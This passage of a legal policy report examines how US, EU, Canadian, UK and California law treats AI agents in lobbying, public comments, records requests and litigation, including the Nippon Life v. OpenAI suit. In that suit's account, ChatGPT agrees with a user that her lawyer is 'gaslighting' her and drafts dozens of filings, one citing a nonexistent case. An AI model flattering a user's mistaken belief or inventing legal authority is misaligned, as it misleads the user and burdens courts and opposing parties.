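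AI use has since become common in related professions. According to AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of the American political consultants who responded used AI at work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. The University of Minnesota's *Attitudes towards AI in public relations and the general public* (2026) describes a survey of 500 communications professionals. About 75% used generative AI, but only 12% of those users said they used AI agents.

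Lobbyists describe using AI mostly for research and preparation. The training slides in the Public Affairs Council's *Delivering & measuring value with AI* (2026) suggest rehearsing a meeting by uploading a policymaker's CV and speeches and asking the AI to play that person. *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) reports that some Canadian firms are looking into building their own software, while others avoid AI entirely. One firm's policy lets AI inform its lobbyists' research but not do their work.

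Even this modest use, with nothing delegated to an autonomous agent, can affect registration because preparation counts towards the 20% threshold. An employee who spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on lobbying, most of it research, is at 25%. If AI saves three of those hours and the employee fills them with non-lobbying work, the share falls to 17.5%. The employee may then no longer count as a lobbyist, despite meeting the same officials.

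### Working for a foreign principal

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be a foreign government, a foreign political party, or a person or company based abroad. The Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* defines an agent of a foreign principal as a person who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of that principal. A person can also qualify by taking instructions from someone whom a foreign principal largely controls or finances.

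The person must also do certain kinds of work. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists public relations, political consulting, raising or spending money, and representing the foreign principal before federal officials, and the statute adds other political activities in the United States. The definition has no 20% test, so an American consultant who spends two hours a week running an AI agent for a foreign government would have to register unless an exemption applied.

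The software can't be a foreign agent, because the definition applies to a "person", which includes individuals, companies, organisations and other combinations of individuals (*22 U.S.C. § 611*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack). A provider is a company, so it could in principle qualify. If a foreign ministry rents an AI agent and types "stop the new heating rule", then under a very literal reading, the provider would be acting at the ministry's request. But under that reading, every email service with a foreign government customer would also be a foreign agent, so a court would probably want more, such as evidence that the provider's staff helped plan the campaign.

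FARA works less well when a foreign government lobbies without an intermediary. A foreign ministry that wants to influence Congress has good reasons to hire a Washington firm, which knows congressional staff and has to register. With a capable AI agent, the ministry might lobby from its own capital instead. FARA's definition of a foreign agent covers employees, including the ministry's civil servants, but it's uncertain whether sending emails from abroad counts as political activity "within the United States".

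Registered foreign agents must also conspicuously label "informational materials" that they transmit in the United States for the foreign principal. The label discloses the principal, so a congressional aide couldn't tell from it whether AI wrote the email. In January 2025, the Justice Department proposed rules that would define "informational materials" for the first time, in terms of efforts to influence US policy or public opinion, according to FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department was considering a final rule with many of the proposals, and expected it to clarify the labelling of digital media. FARA.us' *Final Rules Finally* notes that the department gave no date for a decision.

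Someone who ignores these duties may currently face little risk of prosecution. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes a February 2025 memorandum in which the Attorney General limited criminal charges under FARA to cases of traditional espionage, which are very different from an unlabelled email campaign about boilers.

### Registers in the EU, Canada and the UK

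The EU's Transparency Register is the broadest of the three. It covers organisations and individuals who try to influence EU policy or legislation, including by taking part in consultations or organising grassroots campaigns, and it sets no minimum number of hours spent lobbying. A campaign of automated emails would therefore count, whether a person or an AI agent sent them. Enforcement is weak because registration is mainly a condition for privileges such as meeting a European commissioner, so an unregistered association can still email members of the European Parliament.

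Canada's federal Lobbying Act is closer to the American law, with some differences. Paid consultants must register however little time they spend lobbying. Organisations that lobby for themselves must register if their employees' lobbying, added together, would make up a significant part of one employee's duties. An organisation therefore can't avoid registering by dividing the work among several people, but the test still measures human work, so using an AI agent could reduce the total. Registrants must also disclose when they urge the public to put pressure on officials.

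Canadian lobbyists also have a code of conduct. Lobbying Commissioner Nancy Bélanger told Cnockaert that lobbyists who use AI must still act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead anyone with the data they share. She also warned against using AI to check whether someone is complying with the law, because it often confuses the federal rules with those of other jurisdictions. A director who asks an AI agent whether the association needs to register could easily get the answer for the wrong country.

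The UK-wide register is much narrower. It covers consultant lobbyists, meaning businesses that clients pay to communicate with ministers or the most senior civil servants. A landlords' association that writes on its own behalf doesn't have to register, with or without AI. Emails to ordinary members of Parliament and grassroots campaigns don't count either. A consultancy whose AI agent wrote to a minister for a client probably would have to register, because the test doesn't depend on hours spent lobbying. Scotland has a separate register for face-to-face lobbying, including by video call, so it doesn't cover an agent that only sends emails.

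### Ways to repair the American law

Congress could drop the 20% test and make every organisation register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. This would be simple because registered organisations already estimate their spending. The rule would cover the landlords' association in the example, but only because of the boiler study. Without the study, the whole campaign costs about $3,060. A threshold that makes sense for human salaries will miss a lot of automated lobbying, but lowering it to $3,000 would force many small charities to register because their directors visit Washington a few times a year.

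Counting contacts would work better. An organisation might have to register if it messaged more than, say, 100 covered officials in a quarter. The records needed to count contacts often exist already. For example, Legisletter's *Government Relations Software* advertises AI-written letters and contact details for more than 12,500 congressional staff. It also advertises a log of each message's sender, content, time and delivery, which customers can export for their lobbying reports.

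One objection to counting contacts is that the count is a poor measure of influence. A lobbyist who has dinner with a committee chair five times probably achieves more than a small charity that emails 400 aides, most of whom delete the message. Congress would also have to decide whether a newsletter to 400 aides is one contact or 400. These are good reasons to keep the hours test for human lobbyists and add a contact test alongside it.

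Another option is to require registrants to report their use of AI. Asking how many messages they sent without a human reading them first would be more informative than asking whether they used AI, because nearly everyone would soon answer "yes" to that, including people who had only used it to fix their grammar. But registrants could avoid reporting unread messages by having someone click "approve" on each one, and only organisations that already had to register would have to answer. Any such requirement would also have to respect constitutional limits on forced disclosure.

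Paid grassroots campaigns are the largest gap in the disclosure rules, and the gap is older than AI. The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't count money spent persuading the public to contact officials. In an example from the official guidance, a company that wants a bypass built must count what it spends preparing its lobbying plan, but not what it spends on advertisements urging citizens to write to their representatives. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reports that registered federal lobbying brought in more than $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term. That figure largely excludes paid grassroots work, influencers, public relations and polling.

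AI makes this gap easier to use. Instead of sending 400 emails itself, the landlords' agent could write to the association's members, briefly interview each one and draft a personal letter for them to send. Those would be the members' own letters, and nobody pays the members to lobby, so even a strict limit on the association's contacts wouldn't apply to them.

The main objection to covering grassroots campaigns is that ordinary people also use them to organise. A reporting duty could burden a neighbourhood group that pays for a mailing, and could discourage people from joining unpopular causes. In 2007, the Senate removed a grassroots disclosure provision from a lobbying reform bill after advocacy groups raised similar objections. A high spending threshold would protect most small groups. Some registrants already account for grassroots spending because they choose to report under tax-law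 definitions that include it, and the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House don't let them subtract it. But a high threshold would also miss cheap automated campaigns, so Congress would again need to count messages as well as money.

In late 2025 the Senate passed two lobbying disclosure bills, both about foreign influence. Neither changes the 20% test. Kelner, a lawyer at Covington, explains that one would require registrants to name foreign governments and parties that help direct their lobbying, even if they don't pay for it. The other would require registrants to disclose when they are using the Lobbying Disclosure Act to satisfy a duty under FARA. In early 2026 it was uncertain whether the House would take up the bills.

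California considered extending SB 1159's exclusion of AI systems to the Political Reform Act, which governs lobbying and campaign finance in the state. The bill covered that Act in April 2026, according to the legislative analysis on GovBuddy, but the enacted version does not amend it. Including it would probably have made little difference to registration, because it would have confirmed that software can't be a lobbyist without requiring the people using the software to register.

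## May an AI agent comment, petition or request records for someone?

An AI agent may generally comment, petition or request records for someone. The federal lobbying rules exempt public comments and formal petitions to an agency, and no general federal law stops a landlords' association, for example, from having an AI agent write and file them or request public records. Problems arise when someone files thousands at once or files them in other people's names, both of which people were doing before language models could write a competent letter.

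### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, invited comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. More than 22 million comments arrived, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

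Both sides had submitted fake comments. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. Its marketing contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all of them fabricated the responses instead. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names and addresses. A program that pastes a name above stock text was enough for both campaigns, so neither needed a language model.

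### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

A case in Southern California made American officials worry about AI. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising to 90% of heater sales by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that this would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 emails came in against these rules. The board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

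The emails came through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who had paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is not implausible for a well-targeted campaign.

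The district's staff had doubts about the comments. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask about their comments. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one.

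Three out of five is weak evidence that 60% of the emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false comments would run from about 15% to about 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 emails. The five were not a random sample, because they chose to reply. People who discover that a stranger has used their name may be more likely to answer than people who remember sending a letter. Someone who tapped a button in a campaign message might also fail to recognise the letter it produced. If all 167 people who did not reply had sent their comments, the false share among those contacted would be under 2%, and if none of them had, it would be almost 99%. The district said that it could draw no definitive conclusion.

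The district contacted enough people but had no way to get them to answer. With 172 replies from a random sample, it could have estimated the false share to within about seven percentage points. Three denials are still a good reason to investigate, and CleanTechnica (2026) reported that California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to do so.

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails, either, although they are the best-known American example of supposedly AI-generated comments. Early coverage suggested it had, but Clevinger has since denied to the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick used AI tools in this campaign, while confirming that it offers clients AI that personalises messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from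 AI* reports that the district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect but didn't definitively conclude that AI had generated them.

The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with an interest in attracting clients, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But the board had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Still, one changed vote would have turned 7 to 5 into a tie, so the emails could have mattered even if they persuaded few members.

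### Other floods

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district plans to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the emails raising concerns about the rule, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. Sierra Club (2026) identifies the software as Speak4 and the organiser as the Common Sense Coalition, which the Council backs. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. District staff have since recommended delaying the rule by a year.

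Chevron, an oil company and Council member, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't answer Green's questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the donation isn't good evidence that Chevron paid for them.

The numbers were much larger in Washington State, but the evidence is less clear. The legislature's website lets anyone sign in for or against a bill before a hearing, and legislators see the totals. In February 2026, tens of thousands of people apparently signed in against a 9.9% tax on incomes above $1 million. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the listed opponents included a state senator, listed twice, and dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax.

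The committee's chair, April Berg, reported "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" in the Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026). According to the Everett Post, she said at the hearing that there were over 19,000 duplicates. Duplicates aren't necessarily fraudulent, since some people click twice and some share a name. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus replied in *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* that the opposition was real and that the website had safeguards against bots. Wilson says the campaign was apparently the first of its kind to use an AI-backed system, but Berg's statement doesn't mention AI.

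*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, is the most detailed attempt to find out how much the fraud mattered. It analysed 123,289 sign-in records and found odd patterns among both supporters and opponents of the tax. In one batch, 934 sign-ins in favour of the tax arrived during a five-hour period before dawn with no repeated names, when chance alone should have produced about 60 repeats. After the analysis removed every name that appeared only at night, roughly 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters remained.

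The blog goes too far in calling these people "legitimate", because a false sign-in at noon would pass the test. It is probably right that fraud didn't create the majority, because about 81,000 of the opponents' names would have to be false for the two sides to be level. But the union leaders' names were on the wrong side, and the legislature had no quick way to find out how many others were.

Federal agencies receive AI-written comments too. *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by GAO, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, examined how the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handle comments on tax rules. A 2023 proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrency drew 44,821 comments. Some commenters reported using AI, while others complained that AI-written "spam" would drown out their concerns. The IRS has software that groups near-identical letters, but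 officials told GAO that AI gives each sender different wording for the same point. The IRS has no policy on mass or AI-written comments and no way to identify the AI-written ones.

The officials also said they had enough staff to handle the comments on the digital-asset rule and that the volume didn't substantially change their timetable. So this is decent evidence that the agency was unprepared, but not that it was unable to cope.

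In the UK, the worry is about planning applications. A service called Objector offers "policy-backed objections in minutes" to people who dislike a proposed development near their homes. It scans the application, ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters and speeches, according to a Guardian article quoted in the California Assembly privacy committee's June 2026 analysis of SB 1159. Two Kent residents designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. Neighbours who use Objector are real people with real objections, even if unattractive ones, and the service just saves them time.

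### Volume, machine authorship and false attribution

These cases involve three separate problems, though news reports tend to call them all "AI comments". Volume means more submissions arrive than officials can easily handle. Machine authorship means software wrote the text. False attribution means a submission carries the name of someone who didn't write or approve it.

High volume, false attribution and machine authorship can each occur without the others. The 2017 comments were numerous and falsely attributed, but producing them did not require AI. Supporters of the Sydney go-kart track used AI to write many submissions, probably without any false names. An Objector letter that one neighbour reads and signs involves only machine authorship, and a single letter forged by hand involves only false attribution.

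The harm from machine authorship, false attribution and volume depends on what the consultation is for. Some consultations are meant to collect reasons and evidence. If the landlords' agent points out that the regulator has left installation costs out of its estimate for new boilers, the point is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. Machine authorship therefore does little harm in itself, although an agent that invents boiler prices gives officials more to check. False attribution matters when the evidence depends on the speaker. "My flat was 12 degrees all January" is useful only if it describes a real tenant's flat. Volume mainly takes up officials' time, but it can also make them miss the one comment that contains something new.

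Other consultations, openly or not, count how many people support or oppose a proposal. Washington's sign-in page does only that. False attribution does the most damage in these consultations, because each false name adds a false vote. High volume isn't a problem in itself, since a board with 20,000 real opponents ought to hear from all of them. Machine authorship matters in a less direct way. Christopher Cabaldon, the California state senator behind SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", which shows officials how much people care. If AI removes the effort, a message shows less about how strongly the sender feels.

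Cabaldon's argument has some merit, but form letters and one-click petitions removed most of the effort long ago. Effort is also a poor measure of how much someone cares. A tenant who works nights may care more about the heating rule than a retired landlord who writes to the council every week.

Officials notice how many comments they receive, even in a rulemaking that is supposed to weigh reasons, so an association has an incentive to send a few thousand short comments along with a careful technical one. Machine authorship adds to the burden on officials because it can word each letter differently. An official can read one of 5,000 identical letters and set the rest aside, but any of 5,000 differently worded letters might contain a new point, so a person or a program has to check them all.

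An agency has to search for records in response to each request, rather than weigh or count the requests. California's Public Records Act gives agencies ten days to determine whether they hold records that they must disclose. A thousand requests from one person's software take as much work to answer as a thousand from real people, so the problem is almost entirely volume. The same would be true of petitions to make or repeal a rule, because a federal agency that denies one normally has to give at least a brief reason.

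### SB 1159, clause by clause

California's legislature passed SB 1159 in final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027.

Its main clauses stop AI systems from counting as a "person" or "member of the public" under seven laws. Two cover public records, one for agencies and one for the legislature, and two cover open meetings, one for state bodies and one for local ones. The other three are the California Environmental Quality Act, the California Coastal Act and the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which covers rulemaking and administrative hearings.

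By themselves, these exclusions change very little. The California Assembly committee's analysis acknowledges that no government agency was treating AI as a person, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". If the landlords' agent requests records for the association, the requester is still the association. The law's opening section says that these statutes presuppose participants with consciousness and moral agency, among other qualities. The exclusion applies to AI systems whether or not they have those qualities, so a city clerk does not have to decide whether a chatbot is conscious.

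The next clause lets a natural person (a human being) use AI for their "own engagement" with an agency at an ordinary human volume and frequency. It expressly includes assistive technology for people with disabilities. The clause clearly covers a tenant whose agent files one comment on the heating rule, but probably not one whose agent files a new comment every day for six weeks.

Between those two cases, the standard is hard to apply because ordinary participation varies widely. Oakland Privacy, a group that opposed the bill, mentions the "City Hall gadflies" who come in every day to get printouts or speak on every item. A clerk would have to decide whether an AI agent that does the same for a shy person is behaving like an ordinary person.

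The law is also vague about what happens to someone who exceeds the limit. They lose the assurance that their AI use is allowed, but the law imposes no fine and doesn't tell agencies to reject the extra submissions. An agency might treat those submissions as coming from the software, which isn't a "person", and ignore them. A court could reasonably rule that a human still sent them, using software.

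Another clause forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a human being appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. It covers government agencies generally, not just proceedings under the seven laws. This is the most useful part of SB 1159 because it directly addresses false attribution, which distorts a head count the most. But it has two large gaps.

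The clause applies only to people who use AI. The enacted text on GovBuddy defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Someone who takes 20,000 names from a spreadsheet and pastes them under a stock letter may not be using AI in this sense. If Clevinger's denial is accurate, the clause wouldn't have applied to the Southern California emails even if every name on them had been false. It is odd to make the wrongness of forging a resident's letter depend on the software used, though other laws, such as those on impersonation and false statements, might apply.

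The word "knowingly" creates the other gap, because a director who never looks at the log may not know that the agent has signed three hundred members' names. The clause also sets no penalty of its own.

SB 1159 also allows agencies to use verification tools to look for AI-generated content. These tools may detect that AI wrote a comment, but they can't show whether the person named on the comment agreed to it.

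The California governor's office gave a simpler account of the new rules in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), saying that comments at local government meetings "must come from real people, not AI bots". That is fair if it means that a real person has to be behind each comment, but the rules don't require a person to write it.

### The arguments for and against

Cities and counties were the bill's main supporters. Their associations argued that automated tools could overwhelm agencies and "crowd out the voices of actual members of the public". Small local governments are most at risk, because a town clerk who receives 500 records requests has no department to pass them to. Cabaldon also described AI agents that could file endless requests and petitions, or impersonate people on video calls. The Bay Area air district and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry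 group, also supported the bill.

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, a group that defends free speech and access to government records, opposed it. They asked how an official would know whether AI had written something. Oakland Privacy said officials would probably have to invade commenters' privacy to find out accurately. California's local open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias, and checking whether "Jane from Fresno" is human could easily turn into checking her identity. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could declare a requester to be an AI and refuse to hand over the records.

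Both groups also thought the bill was unnecessary. Agencies can already ask people to narrow overly broad or burdensome records requests, and forged letters and bulk emails existed before AI. The First Amendment Coalition gave the example of reporters or researchers who use an AI tool to ask many California agencies for the same kind of record.

They wrote before the legislature added the clause that protects people's own use of AI. That clause answers part of their objection, since a city can't easily refuse a single request just because a chatbot drafted it. But the volume test that came with it creates a new risk for the people they were most worried about. A researcher who sends the same request to all 58 California counties has sent far more requests than most people ever will. The clause refers to engagement with "a governmental agency", so the best reading is probably that each county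 should count only the requests it receives. On that reading, the researcher has sent each county one request, which is an ordinary number.

The opponents have the better argument about records requests, because existing powers to narrow a request can address the burden regardless of who or what wrote the request. On comments, the supporters' argument is stronger, since the Southern California district did not learn from "existing tools" how many of its 20,000 emails were genuine. It wouldn't have learned that from SB 1159 either, but a ban on false attribution at least gives people a reason to keep proof of consent.

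The law could do the most harm when an agency refuses a request. An agency that suspects software sent a request on nobody's behalf should have to write back and ask before refusing it. If a person or an organisation answers, there is a requester. SB 1159 doesn't require this step.

### What the volume test means for associations and companies

The clause that protects AI use mentions only natural persons, although several of the seven laws still define "person" to include companies and associations. So the landlords' association can request records and comment on rules, but the law doesn't expressly allow it to use AI to do so.

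An agency that wanted to ignore the association's AI-written request could argue that the legislature protected human beings and deliberately left organisations out. The association could reply that it doesn't need protection, because nothing in SB 1159 prohibits an organisation from using software. The association's reading is probably better. The law's opening section says the terms still cover "legally recognized entities", and it would be strange if a company could use AI to write to its customers but not to ask a city for a zoning map. No court has had the chance to decide this question.

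Even if the protection extends to organisations, the test fits them badly because it compares AI use with ordinary participation by one person. A statewide association with a legal department may file dozens of comments a year without AI, which is normal for such a group but a lot for one person. A sensible court would compare it with similar organisations, but the text doesn't provide for that.

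The test hardly restricts organised campaigns. Suppose the association's agent contacts three hundred members, drafts a different comment for each and files only the ones that members approve. Each of those members has sent one comment, which is ordinary participation. The same would be true of 20,000 residents who each approved one email through a platform like CiviClick. SB 1159 therefore limits one obsessive person with an AI agent more than it limits a well-funded campaign with a large mailing list. That seems right for counting how many people hold a view, as long as the approvals are real, but it does little to help the officials who have to read the comments.

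The association would be in trouble if it knowingly skipped the approvals. Filing three hundred versions of its own argument under its own name would also achieve little, since any official who sorts the comments by sender will see that they came from one participant.

### Comments to federal agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider all the relevant matter that commenters present, though not to change a rule in response to each comment. IRS officials told GAO that a unique comment needs to be considered whether or not AI generated it. An agency that threw out every comment it suspected AI had written would risk losing in court if one of them had raised an important point that the agency never answered.

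The duty is to answer each distinct point, so four hundred comments that make the same argument need only one answer. For an association, a single comment with good data on boiler costs therefore carries more legal weight than many comments that repeat one argument. Repetition helps only if officials or their political superiors are counting the comments.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends better procedures to agencies, issued advice on all three problems in 2021. According to GAO's summary, it suggested using software to find duplicates among mass comments. Agencies could then post one example of an identical letter or report how many copies they had received. For falsely attributed comments, the Conference advised agencies to let people whose names had been used ask to have the comment removed or their names taken off it. It also advised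 agencies to flag computer-generated comments.

The last piece of advice is now hard to follow. The Conference defined a computer-generated comment as one where software replaces both the human writing and the human contact with the agency. This covers an AI agent that writes and files a comment by itself, but not a director who asks a chatbot for a draft and then submits it. The two comments could be identical, so an agency would have to know who wrote and filed each one to flag the right one. The IRS has no means of identifying even which comments were written by AI.

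H.R. 9643, a bill in the House of Representatives, would turn some of this advice into law. The committee's version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the time of submission, whether a human being submitted each electronic comment. It also covers how agencies identify and manage mass comments. The bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) called for guidance on labelling mass comments in a form that both people and software can read. An earlier bill with nearly identical provisions reached the House floor in May 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024) but never became law.

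A House committee approved H.R. 9643 in 2026 by 24 votes to 19. The vote doesn't change what agencies have to do, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it first.

Human verification would make full automation harder, which might reduce the volume of comments. It would do much less to prevent false attribution, because a person can submit a comment in somebody else's name. It can also be cheap to get around. Unmitigated Risk notes that commercial services pay people to solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, for about $1 to $3 per thousand submissions. At the higher price, getting 20,000 comments past such a check would cost $60. The check might also block the landlords' association's agent from filing an honest comment that the director had approved.

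Agencies could instead email the person named on each comment and count only confirmed comments. This would catch many false names, but not those submitted with a fake email address. It would also exclude many real comments. Only two of the 172 people the Southern California district contacted confirmed their letters, and at that rate only about 230 of 20,000 emails would count. More people would presumably confirm if asked a minute after commenting, but some real residents would still miss the request or give up. Plummer, who wants the Southern California emails investigated, told Planning Magazine that extra safeguards will discourage people from taking part.

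## May an AI agent represent someone in a lawsuit?

An AI agent may not represent someone in an American court, because only the parties themselves and licensed lawyers may present a case there. It can still do much of the work behind a lawsuit, but courts haven't settled whether the company that provides the agent is then practising law without a licence.

### Who may act in court

Federal law lets people conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel", and the states have similar rules. A company or association generally has to use a lawyer, though many states make an exception for small claims. A friend without a law licence can't represent someone in court, even for free. Some public agencies do allow non-lawyers to represent people, for example in claims for Social Security benefits.

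Courts have long refused to let unlicensed friends represent people in lawsuits. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a legal brief because a party's unlicensed agent had signed it. The court said that licensing protected the party from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

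If the heating rule becomes final, the landlords' association therefore needs a lawyer to challenge it. The AI agent can draft the complaint, but the lawyer has to check it, sign it and take responsibility for it. An individual landlord could sue without a lawyer, with the agent's help. But the association would be taking a risk if it had its agent write a separate complaint for each of its three hundred members. The members may represent themselves, but the association would be doing legal work for other people, which requires a licence even if software does the work.

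### What counts as practising law

Each state's courts and legislature define the practice of law, which covers more than speaking in court. Illinois has one of the broader definitions, which Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI. The definition includes preparing court papers and legal documents, advising clients, and "all action taken for them in matters connected with the law". Read literally, it would cover an accountant who explains a tax bill, so courts have to decide case by case how far it applies. In other states, the test is whether a task requires legal judgement about a particular person's situation.

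Many rules against practicing law without a license distinguish general legal information from personal advice. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms, because the author offered the same text to everyone and had no personal contact with readers.

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant asks a friend who has no law licence for help. The friend may say how many days the tenant has to respond, because that is information, but probably may not suggest arguing that a broken boiler reduced the rent owed, because that is advice about one person's case. The friend can usually type the tenant's own words into a court form, but usually can't decide what the form should say. Once the tenant has signed the form, the friend can deliver it to the court, because delivery is clerical work. Negotiating with the landlord's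 lawyer to settle the case on the tenant's behalf is usually legal work.

An AI agent can do all of this. If the law treats the agent as the tenant's tool, the tenant is doing the work and needs no licence. If it treats the agent as a service its provider performs for the tenant, the provider is in the same position as the friend.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is among the first lawsuits over which of these views is right for a general-purpose chatbot. Nippon filed it in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, over the conduct of Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer.

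According to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, Dela Torre claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024, giving up all claims related to the policy and agreeing to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again.

A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case because of errors in the settlement. He replied that there were no such errors and that she couldn't reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT agreed that he was, and she fired her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, alleging that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had seen some of the terms only later.

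Federal Rule 60(b) lets a judge reopen a case because of fraud or new evidence if the party asks within a year. Two days before the year ran out, Dela Torre notified the court that she was representing herself. The judge refused her request to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

By then she had also begun a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case, and 44 motions and similar papers in the second, along with 14 requests for the judge to accept supposed facts without proof. It attributes all of them to ChatGPT, partly because some contain a scales-of-justice icon that ChatGPT produces and one cites a case that doesn't exist. Dela Torre has called ChatGPT a tool designed for people like her.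 It is less clear how Nippon knows about the gaslighting conversation. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, could not establish whether Nippon had obtained Dela Torre's chat history.

Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI allegedly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement. Nippon has to prove that OpenAI knew about the contract and intentionally caused the breach without justification.
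- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre allegedly used court procedures to harass Nippon, and OpenAI allegedly helped.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI allegedly gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages would be 33 times the costs, and the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. Nippon also wants orders that stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal assistance and from practising law in Illinois. Depending on how the court defined "practising law", the second order could affect everyone in the state who asks ChatGPT about a lease.

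Nippon's unlicensed-practice claim relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, a mid-1800s law under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. Nippon didn't plead the state's 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly advises customers.

### OpenAI's defence and Nippon's answer

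In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. On a motion like this, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether OpenAI would have broken the law if they were, so a ruling won't establish what ChatGPT told Dela Torre.

RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's main arguments. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". It says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice".

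In a later filing, OpenAI argued that litigation privilege bars the claims, according to *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (Mealey's, 2026). This privilege protects people from being sued over what they say as part of a lawsuit. It normally covers parties, witnesses and lawyers, so OpenAI has to explain why it should also cover a company that says it was none of these.

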